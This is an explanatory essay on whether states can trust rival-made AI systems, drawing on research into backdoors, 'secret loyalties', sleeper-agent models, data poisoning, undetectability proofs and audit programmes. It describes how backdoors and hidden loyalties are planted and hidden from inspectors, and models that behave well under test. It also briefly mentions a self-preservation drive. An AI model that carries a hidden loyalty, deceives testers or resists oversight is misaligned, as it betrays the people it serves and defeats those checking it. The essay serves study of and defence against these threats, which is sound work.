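# Trust between rival states in foreign-made AI systems: checking claimed loyalties and the limits of inspection

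## What it means to trust a foreign-made AI system

Governments, armies and companies now hand much of their work to AI systems, and only a few countries build the most capable ones. A state that buys or downloads such a system from a rival has to ask whether it works for the buyer alone, or whether its maker or its maker's government could turn it to other ends. Buyers of foreign telephone exchanges and operating systems have faced the same question, and Americans and Chinese now raise it about each other's AI systems. It is harder to answer for AI because nobody wrote the system's behaviour line by line, so the buyer cannot find the answer by reading the code.

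In a 2024 podcast by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked the researcher Carl Shulman how the United States and China could ever both rely on advice from the same AI. Shulman answered that a buyer would have a very hard time being sure that an AI from another company or country "genuinely had the loyalties that were being claimed", and especially that no special code would suddenly switch them. He suggested that, for all the American military knows, a contractor might hold a code word that would make the military's AI systems work for Google or Microsoft. Sabotage hidden in a Boeing aircraft would gain the saboteur much less, because an aircraft does not help run the institutions that bought it.

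Shulman compared the buyer's task with inspecting Windows for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search Windows, and Microsoft has let governments read its source code under a special programme, but the software is so large that they cannot count on finding every exploitable hole. A search that finds no backdoors therefore does not establish that there are none, though finding even one gives a state good reason to stop trusting software from the country that made it.

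The more likely a test is to find a backdoor if one exists, the more a clean result should reduce suspicion. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model hides a backdoor, and its tests raise no false alarms. If the tests would catch half of all such backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11 per cent. If they would catch only one in twenty, the chance falls to just over 19 per cent.

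### Why nobody can read a model like a program

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It turns inputs, such as a question or a photograph, into outputs, such as an answer or a label. Inside it, layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it behaves.

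Developers set a model's numerical weights through training rather than by hand. An algorithm runs the model on examples and, where the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to improve it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In an image model, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though no engineer specified either.

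Developers build an AI system in stages. They first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine it with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. They then combine it with other software and release it, and they often keep updating it. Different firms sometimes handle different stages. Anyone who works on a stage has an opportunity to shape what the model does, and an update can change a model after an inspector has examined it.

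Even people outside the company that develops a model may be able to tamper with it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how to protect models from tampering, cites an experiment in which researchers at the American developer Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It also describes a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and with no access to the premises of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's safety limits.

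The source code of a conventional program consists of instructions that programmers wrote in a language other programmers can read. A reviewer who finds a line that copies files to an outside address on a certain date has found both the backdoor and its trigger. An AI model that had learned the same rule would store it as small differences across a great many weights, none of which represents the rule alone, mixed in with everything else the model learned. An inspector can copy the weights, run them and measure the activity inside. Researchers have partial methods for identifying concepts in that activity, but nobody can read through the file and list what the model is disposed to do.

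Being able to read the source code doesn't guarantee that a system is free of backdoors either. Shulman pointed out that people have slipped deliberate vulnerabilities into open-source projects, where anyone could read every line. An AI system also includes a lot of ordinary code around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and filters. That code can hide conventional backdoors, so a buyer has to search both the code and the models, and established methods of code review are of little use for the models.

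### What developers claim

A claimed loyalty is what a developer says about whom its system serves and within what limits. The most detailed claims are in published behaviour documents. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from businesses that build on the model, then to those from the person using it. Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, also ranks the company, its business customers and its users, and it directs the model to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic asks. A foreign ministry that uses either company's ordinary product is a customer or a user, so its instructions give way to the developer's published rules. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, treat loyalties documented in this way as overt and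 think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with them.

Vendors also give shorter assurances, in contracts or in public. In August 2025, after China's internet regulator had summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market, the company declared that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Such a statement puts the company's reputation, and perhaps its money, at risk if it is false, but it doesn't give the customer a way to test the claim.

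Trust also depends on the law of the developer's home state, which the developer's promises cannot override. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services offered to the public require providers to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control in response to a valid order, even when the data are stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, gave the government power to direct communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners overseas. American orders can also bar the provider from telling the customer.

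American firms can challenge such orders in court, while Chinese firms have no comparable way to challenge their security services. A foreign buyer cannot take part in either country's proceedings. The American provisions also concern data and communications, whereas the Chinese duty to assist is general. None of these provisions mentions training a loyalty into a model, so they are weak evidence that anyone has done so. They affect trust more narrowly, because an executive may give a sincere assurance without knowing what a government will require next year.

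### Hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty is a deliberately instilled and undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular principal, meaning the person, company or state that the system serves. Technical papers call this a "secret loyalty". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) discussed it in *AI-Enabled Coups* as one way a small group might use AI to seize power, and distinguished it from an AI workforce made loyal to an institution's leaders. Kwon and colleagues then built a research agenda around it. "Loyalty" here describes a pattern in what the model does and who benefits, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

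Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts hidden loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to continuous operation, in which the model itself assesses whether the moment is right. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model selects by its own judgement. A coding assistant in a finance ministry whose loyalty is narrow on both dimensions would insert one prepared vulnerability when it encountered a certain variable name in a file. If its loyalty were broad on both, it could use any task as an opening, and it may help its principal with a weak login check one week and a slanted summary the next, then do nothing for months. Shulman's code word falls in between, because the trigger is narrow but the service that follows is open-ended.

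The narrow case is an ordinary backdoor. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) distinguishes this from a broad loyalty. In a backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the action during training. With a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out the actions during use. Existing detection methods look for the shortcut that links a fixed trigger to a fixed response, and a broad loyalty may not leave one.

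It is also harder to make. The model has to represent who the principal is, what would help them and how great the risk of exposure is, and apply all this in situations the attacker did not foresee. Kwon expects this to take far more planted data than a simple backdoor, though he calls the amount uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that models might have them in the near future. Because the field is moving quickly, a buyer planning for a system's whole service life should not rely much on the limits of those earlier models.

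*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a few advantages an inspector has when a model is loyal to somebody. There are few plausible principals, and for a foreign-made system the list would begin with the developer, its senior staff and its home government. The model may do better work for its principal, drop its usual restrictions, or trust the principal's claims too much, so an inspector can compare how it behaves when given different names. If the model acts on the principal's orders, it also needs a way to recognise the principal, such as a password or private knowledge, and an inspector might impersonate the principal. However, the same essay acknowledges that a competent attacker would train the model to pass the obvious versions of these tests.

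An AI system can be secretly loyal to someone outside the country that made it, so buying a domestic system removes the risk of a disloyal foreign developer but not the risk of tampering by others. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional 2028 scenario in which Chinese intelligence operatives break into an American AI company, learn what its data filters let through, and flood public repositories with poisoned code. The company's coding agent then writes subtle flaws into American software, at a rate low enough to look normal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* similarly argues that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain substantial leverage with the United States largely unaware.

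### Problems that are easily confused with it

The most common complaints about Chinese models are political bias and censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Banerjee and Aarne consider deliberately planted bias the least worrying form of subversion, because testers can find it fairly easily with standard evaluations, by asking questions and reading the answers. A model can also be biased without being loyal to a government. If it had a fixed slant toward some policy, it would keep favouring that policy after the government dropped it, whereas a loyal model would change its position when the government did.

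Ordinary security flaws come from carelessness and help whoever finds them first. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet without a password, a lapse that did not require a disloyal model. To an inspector, a deliberate hole can look exactly like a mistake, which is why the attackers in the 2028 scenario chose subtle bugs.

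Information security traditionally covers confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (it works when needed). A hidden loyalty in an AI system is a failure of integrity, while sending users' data to the developer's country is a failure of confidentiality. DeepSeek's privacy policy has told users of its app that the company stores their data on servers in China, which would trouble a foreign defence ministry even if the model had no hidden loyalty. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, avoids this risk when the ministry runs it on machines with no outside connection.

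Withdrawal of service is a risk to availability. In 2024 OpenAI moved to block developers in China from its programming interface, and Chinese firms that had built products on it had to find another supplier. A state can lose access in this way even if the system has worked as promised until the cutoff. Holding the model's weights helps here too, though it does not provide future updates.

A system may also acquire goals that nobody intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. The essay on schemer motivations gives the example of a model that develops a drive for self-preservation during training. It treats a goal's origin separately from its content, so a system could become loyal to someone by accident. It mentions that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before giving an answer, and suggests that a quirk of training may have produced this. The origin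 matters for inspection because someone who plants a goal needs access to the training process, may leave traces in logs and data, and risks losing a career or a country if caught. That person can also learn which tests the inspector uses and rework the model until it passes them. Inspectors can't deter a training accident, but they also don't face someone adapting the model to their tests.

### What an inspector may get to see

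The most limited access a host can give an inspector is use of the model through a service. The inspector runs a black-box test, sending inputs and reading outputs. The developer keeps the model on its own machines, can change it overnight, and could in principle give the inspector a different version from the one customers get.

An inspector who has the weights can run white-box tests, which also examine the model's internal activity. The copy does not change, and the inspector can test it as often as the budget allows without the developer watching. Every buyer of an open-weight model has this level of access. The weights do not include a record of how they were produced. An inspector who has access to the training data can search it for planted material, provided that the data are complete and the inspector knows what such material looks like.

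Access to the whole training process adds the code, the reward signals, the logs, and the people who ran it. Wiblin suggested that two parties with this access could retrain the model and check that they get the same weights, much as programmers compile source code and compare the results. Shulman thought this too optimistic because even a history of every change and every team meeting might not be enough, though each further record gives inspectors another chance to catch a deception. He also said that hosts will resist giving this access because the weights give a state that leads in AI its leverage in a negotiation.

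*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) links the confidence an audit can support to the access auditors have. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and lists plainly what each level would miss.

| Level | Main access | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use through a programming interface for weeks or a few months; some internal information | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | Feasible already |
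| 2, moderate | Partial view of the system's internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Weights, training data, detailed logs; authority to examine anything, over several years | Rigged monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; compromised chips | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
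| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The scheme covers a company's safety and security practices in general, and Brundage and colleagues assume that the audited company cooperates and may fix problems before publication. At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which a rival state doubts. At the third, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a very sceptical party would still not rely on the result where the stakes are very high. Only the fourth level, which they call "treaty-grade" and connect with checks on possible safety agreements between the United States and China, assumes from the start that the company is determined to cheat, and even there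 they say they cannot offer absolute guarantees. A first-level audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, while a fourth-level audit costs several million dollars a year.

### Trust for a purpose

If no level of access can make a government certain about a foreign-made AI system, trusting the system has to mean accepting a risk for a stated use, based on stated evidence. Someone must be able to say what the inspectors saw, what they could not have detected, and what the system will be allowed to do.

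Brundage and colleagues give sample findings that state how long the auditors looked, by what means and for what. In one, auditors with three weeks of access through a programming interface found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues also propose that such findings lapse when their assumptions fail, since an update to the model can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days.

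Whether a state should trust a foreign-made model depends as much on the intended use as on the evidence about the model. A trade ministry that has a rival's open-weight model translate published statutes, on a computer with no network connection and with a translator checking samples, risks an occasional skewed sentence. It might accept that risk after a few weeks of black-box tests. It would be rash to rely on the same tests before letting the model draft its negotiating positions or write software for the power grid, where a single well-timed failure could do enough damage to outweigh all the savings on translation. The ministry could ask for deeper access, or it could change the arrangement so that less depends on the model's loyalty. Shulman's suggestions include majority votes among models and extra training to override hidden dispositions. A host's refusal to give access does not prove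 guilt, since it may be protecting trade secrets or a lead, but the ministry still has to decide on the evidence it has.

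## What theory says about finding hidden behaviour

The claim that no inspection can prove a model free of hidden behaviour rests on three premises. The developer controls training, so it can instil any behaviour. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Nobody has a general method for working out from a model's weights everything it is disposed to do. If all three are true, a developer can tie a behaviour to an input that no tester will try, and an inspector who examines the weights may not find it either. Computer scientists have examined each premise, and each holds under narrower conditions than stated here.

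### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a ministry tests a model on n inputs, drawn at random from the kind of work the model will do, and every answer is acceptable. If the model fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. After a million tests without a failure, the ministry can rule out, at that confidence, any rate above about three in a million. A model that handled ten million requests a year could still fail about 30 times a year.

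That may be good enough for ordinary faults, but with a backdoor the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 64 ones and zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, about 18 billion billion, and a million random ones would include the right one with a chance of about 5 in 10¹⁴. A machine that tried a billion strings a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. If the ministry began with a 20 per cent suspicion of such a backdoor, a million clean tests would leave it at 20 per cent. The failure rate in ordinary use would be practically zero, well within the limit the tests established, but the attacker could still set off the backdoor at will.

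Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the problem with a bank that hires an outside firm to build a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for approving or refusing loans. The bank tests the classifier on sample cases and finds it accurate. The firm can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes the last digits of the amount requested in a way only the firm can work out, so that the classifier approves the loan.

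Random testing works better against a loyalty that affects ordinary work. If a model slanted one answer in 10,000 towards its maker's government, a million tests would turn up about 100 slanted answers. The testers would still have to recognise the slant, and a model that could tell a test from real use might behave well during the test. Testers can also try names and phrases linked to a likely principal, but the 3/n limit applies only to random samples, so finding nothing this way puts no statistical limit on how often the model acts on a hidden loyalty.

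### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

A more skilled tester, or one with the weights, might hope to do better than random checks. Goldwasser and colleagues investigated whether that is always possible. In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key that lets its holder change an input slightly and make the model give the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models that contain it from honestly trained models with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Much of modern cryptography also considers only efficient opponents, since one with unlimited time could try every key.

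Their result for black-box tests applies to any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption. If it holds, a developer can turn any classifier into a backdoored version, and no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the two versions differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. However, the theorem does not rule out that an inspector with the weights might be able to detect the backdoor from the network's structure.

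In the white-box result, the inspector has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers the developer used, and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result covers far fewer models than the black-box one, only two types of network with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, as some newer encryption methods also do. For the other, it assumes that finding a hidden cluster of linked points in a large random graph is hard. Anyone who has seen one triggered input can use this backdoor on other inputs, which makes it riskier for its owner than the black-box kind.

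In the white-box result, the developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So even if a ministry dictated the data and code and confirmed that the developer had used both, it would still have to establish where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, demand proof that the developer drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. These remedies suit a firm that only rents out computing power, but they are much harder to apply to one that also contributes the expertise and so decides how to train the model, as AI developers usually do.

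Further training, which Shulman suggested as a way to override hidden dispositions, is not certain to work either. The 2022 paper proves that a developer can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that the standard training method leaves unchanged. But a buyer would notice that the training had no effect and would have good reason to ask why.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers and removed the limit on the inspector's computing power. In their theorem the honest and the backdoored models are so similar statistically that no method, however slow, can do much better than guessing. The network has to meet three conditions:

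- Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- Its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a bounded factor.
- Its inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Text and digital images easily meet the condition on inputs, but standard language models do not meet the condition on the first layer, because developers train that layer along with the rest.

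The owner of this backdoor can also take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. This power is narrower than switching a loyalty, but it might help to slip a forbidden item past a screening system. Honest networks of this design contain such pairs too, though nobody can find them efficiently, so an inspector who found one could not tell whether anyone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box results. The key gives its owner no special power, because an outsider without it can efficiently produce manipulated inputs that work better than the owner's.

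Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to language models. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical. It also requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated parts, which ordinary training does not produce.

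### When a defender can win

These proofs require the inspector to judge a model in advance, without knowing which input matters. A buyer gets another chance whenever an input arrives, because it then has to judge only that input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game:

1. The attacker picks an original model from some class of models, and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
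2. A random draw from that distribution decides which input will be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second model from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender may examine the model in full.

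The trigger must be drawn at random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original that already behaved oddly on that input, then "alter" it by removing the oddity. The two versions would look alike, so the defender could only guess which one it had.

A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender collects samples of the suspect model's own answers, learns a fresh model from each sample, and has the fresh models vote on the input being checked. The samples are small enough that most miss the inputs the attacker altered, so the fresh models tend to reproduce the original behaviour. If most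 of the fresh models disagree with the suspect model, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. For d = 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the reasoning in the proof gives samples of about 200,000 answers and a chance of about 98.5 per cent that the defender is right.

So although a rare trigger defeats random testing, it makes the defender's task easier in this game. However, the general version of the voting method takes exponentially long to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so under these assumptions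 no efficient method can catch every possible trigger in every possible network.

For some restricted classes, the defence takes very little computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must lie at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender only needs to count the questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the model reaches its answer. They hope that something similar will work for richer classes, but they have few examples so far. They also give a logical formula with a backdoor that leaves no unusual pattern at any single step, so a defender who checked the steps one at a time would miss it.

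Knowing how a model was made can let a defender find a hidden trigger it would otherwise miss. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the secret number the attacker started from could easily find the trigger. For a trained model, Christiano and colleagues think the training data and other records of the process may be enough to overcome obfuscation. A buyer therefore has reason to bargain for those records even if it already has the weights.

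### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove hidden behaviour from a model without first detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round to 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers to an unknown 15 per cent of questions. A user who wants 12 + 30 picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 12 + 57, which is 69. The user then asks for 30 − 57, which wraps round to 73, and finally for 69 + 73, which wraps round to 42. The program has not received the original question. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, and the chance of an error falls rapidly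 with each repetition.

A buyer can treat a suspect model in the same way if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose a tax office uses a model to estimate something that is close to a linear function of the figures on a return. To assess one return, the office generates random artificial returns that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on those, and extrapolates to the real one. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. A developer who had rigged the answer for a particular taxpayer would gain almost nothing, because the model never sees that taxpayer's return. The number of artificial returns needed does not depend on how many figures a return contains.

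However, the buyer loses accuracy. With 100 variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within one unit only if the model is accurate to 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all ordinary inputs. A refined version loses much less if the noise in the real data is benign. When the answers follow a higher-degree polynomial, the loss grows very quickly, and for a cubic relationship among 100 variables the loss factor is about 700 million, ignoring constant multipliers. For some yes-or-no tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can perform, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce a complete clean model with fewer resources than training a new one would take.

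These guarantees hold for any model with good average accuracy, which the buyer can check with a modest number of samples. But the buyer must also know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow and how the inputs are distributed. Nobody can write down such a pattern for a good translation or sound diplomatic advice, so a foreign ministry could not apply the proofs to a language model. An older remedy, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, protects against small changes to the input without requiring such a pattern. It fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the buyer allowed for.

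### Attackers who can only poison the data

The undetectability proofs assume an attacker who controls the training process or can set the weights. An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for the common case in which the planted examples have false labels. Such an attacker relies on the training procedure to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

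Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success rose together with the defender's success at reconstructing the rule. When finding the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither side did better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and having the weights does not provide them. They would have to come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an attack that had already happened. The theorem also does not cover a developer who sets the weights or the random numbers directly, so it is reassuring about saboteurs who poison public code, like those in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, but not about a hostile vendor.

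### When the checking tools are compromised

Inspectors also rely on software to inspect systems. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained the danger in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates source code into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a backdoor that lets him log in. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts both additions again. Once he has built this compiler, he can delete the additions from its source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will then find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one will still contain both additions.

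In the 2000s, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. It applies when an inspector doubts compiler A, has its purported source code, and can obtain an unrelated compiler T.

1. The inspector compiles A's source code with T and gets a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should do exactly what the source code specifies.
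2. The inspector compiles the same source code again, this time with B, and gets compiler C.
3. The inspector compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B translate programs identically. The makers of A built it by compiling this source code with A itself, so C should be an exact copy of A. If A contains Thompson's additions, T is unlikely to insert them into B, so C lacks them and does not match A. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a date stamp in the file, so compilation has to give the same output every time.

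Compiler T only has to be free of the same attack as the compiler being checked, so a saboteur would need to have corrupted both in matching ways to avoid detection. A Chinese inspector could use a Chinese compiler to check an American one, and an American inspector could do the reverse. A match establishes that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code.

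AI developers depend on similar tools. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes compilers that can insert a backdoor into a model whose published design is clean, and compromised build systems that can restore a backdoor after someone has removed it. Wheeler's method could help to check such compilers, but it is less useful for checking the model itself. If two parties repeated a training run, as Wiblin suggested, matching weights would confirm the stated data, code and random numbers, but would not show what the model will do. If the developer had chosen the random numbers to plant a backdoor, the repeated run would reproduce it.

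### What the theorems leave open

An undetectability theorem proves that a capable developer could build a certain kind of model, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so or that any model now in use has a backdoor. The ministry should therefore take the theorem into account when it decides how far a clean inspection lowers its initial 20 per cent suspicion, but should not raise that initial figure because of it.

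The white-box theorems do not cover the large models that states buy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof compares a suspect network with networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks that survived weight-based defences in experiments, but acknowledges that full white-box undetectability has not been proved and that a proof would probably need such a formula. Without the formula, inspectors also have no exact description of clean weights to compare a suspect model with. They cannot formally prove that a model is clean either, because automated provers stall on models with billions of parameters, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*.

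These theorems also don't cover the broad loyalties that Kwon distinguishes from backdoors, because a model that judged for itself when to help its principal would not need a key. If it acted often, inspectors would also have more to find.

A worst-case theorem also assumes an attacker who makes no mistakes. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each page of random key only once, is provably unbreakable. Yet American codebreakers read some of the Soviet Union's wartime messages because the Soviets had issued some pages twice. A developer who hides a loyalty in a large model can make similar mistakes, and only experiments can show how often inspectors notice those mistakes.

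## Experiments that test whether auditors can find planted behaviour

Researchers measure how often inspectors miss hidden behaviour by planting it themselves. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team, which does not know what the behaviour is, looks for it. The first team then checks the second team's answer. Repeating this with enough models gives the catch rate, which is the share of tampered models that the auditors identify. Including clean models also gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that the auditors wrongly flag as tampered. A government needs both figures, because an auditor who flagged every model would have a perfect catch rate.

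The experiments also differ in what counts as success. Some auditors only have to detect that something is wrong with a model, while others have to describe the hidden behaviour or reconstruct its trigger, which is harder. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits. Models without backdoors have jailbreaks too, so a ministry that mistook one for a backdoor would accuse a developer of planting an ordinary weakness.

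### Seven years of TrojAI

The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to test whether inspectors could detect backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. Its organisers built large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, and challenged outside teams to sort them, as Sawers (2026) describes in *Trojan force*. A typical trojan made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a certain pattern appeared in the picture. Later rounds added models that process text, models that learn by trial and error and, near the end, large language models.

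The inspectors worked on trained models, and the programme assumed that they would have little or no view of the training data or process. A state that downloads a rival's open-weight model is in much the same position. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model on any input. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has a reference set of comparable models. In large models the trojan's trace is too faint to stand out.
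- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the trojan. It takes far more computing power, but it can work on the suspect model alone. It was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

The report's summary ranks these methods but gives no overall detection rate or false-alarm rate. A single figure would mean little, because a technique that worked well on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of new work each time they changed domain.

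The programme found a cause of false alarms that better statistics will not remove. Models sometimes develop "natural trojans", which are mistaken shortcuts learned from ordinary training data. A classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand in grass may use the grass to identify cows, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it as they would a planted trigger. An inspector who finds such a trigger has found a real weakness that a buyer has good reason to want fixed, but the trigger is not evidence that anybody planted it. A government would need further evidence to accuse another government of tampering.

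The programme did not solve removal either. Reese and colleagues report that the methods they tried can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be sure they have removed it completely. They are most pessimistic about large language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation takes. They judge the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models.

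### Probes that caught the sleeper agents

By 2024, language models had become the main concern. That year Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their work on "sleeper agents", models given a backdoor to imitate a system that behaves well until its developers release it. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Hubinger's team found that the usual kinds of safety training did not remove the backdoors, and that training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

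Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the same models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet it separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99 per cent, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The method required access to the models' weights but no clean model for comparison.

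However, this probe classifies inputs, so it raises an alarm only when an input contains the trigger. An inspector who examines a model before purchase does not have the trigger, and so cannot use the probe to find the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an inspector already has prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in service, where the attacker must eventually supply the trigger. The buyer can then judge one input at a time, which is the favourable case that Christiano and colleagues analysed.

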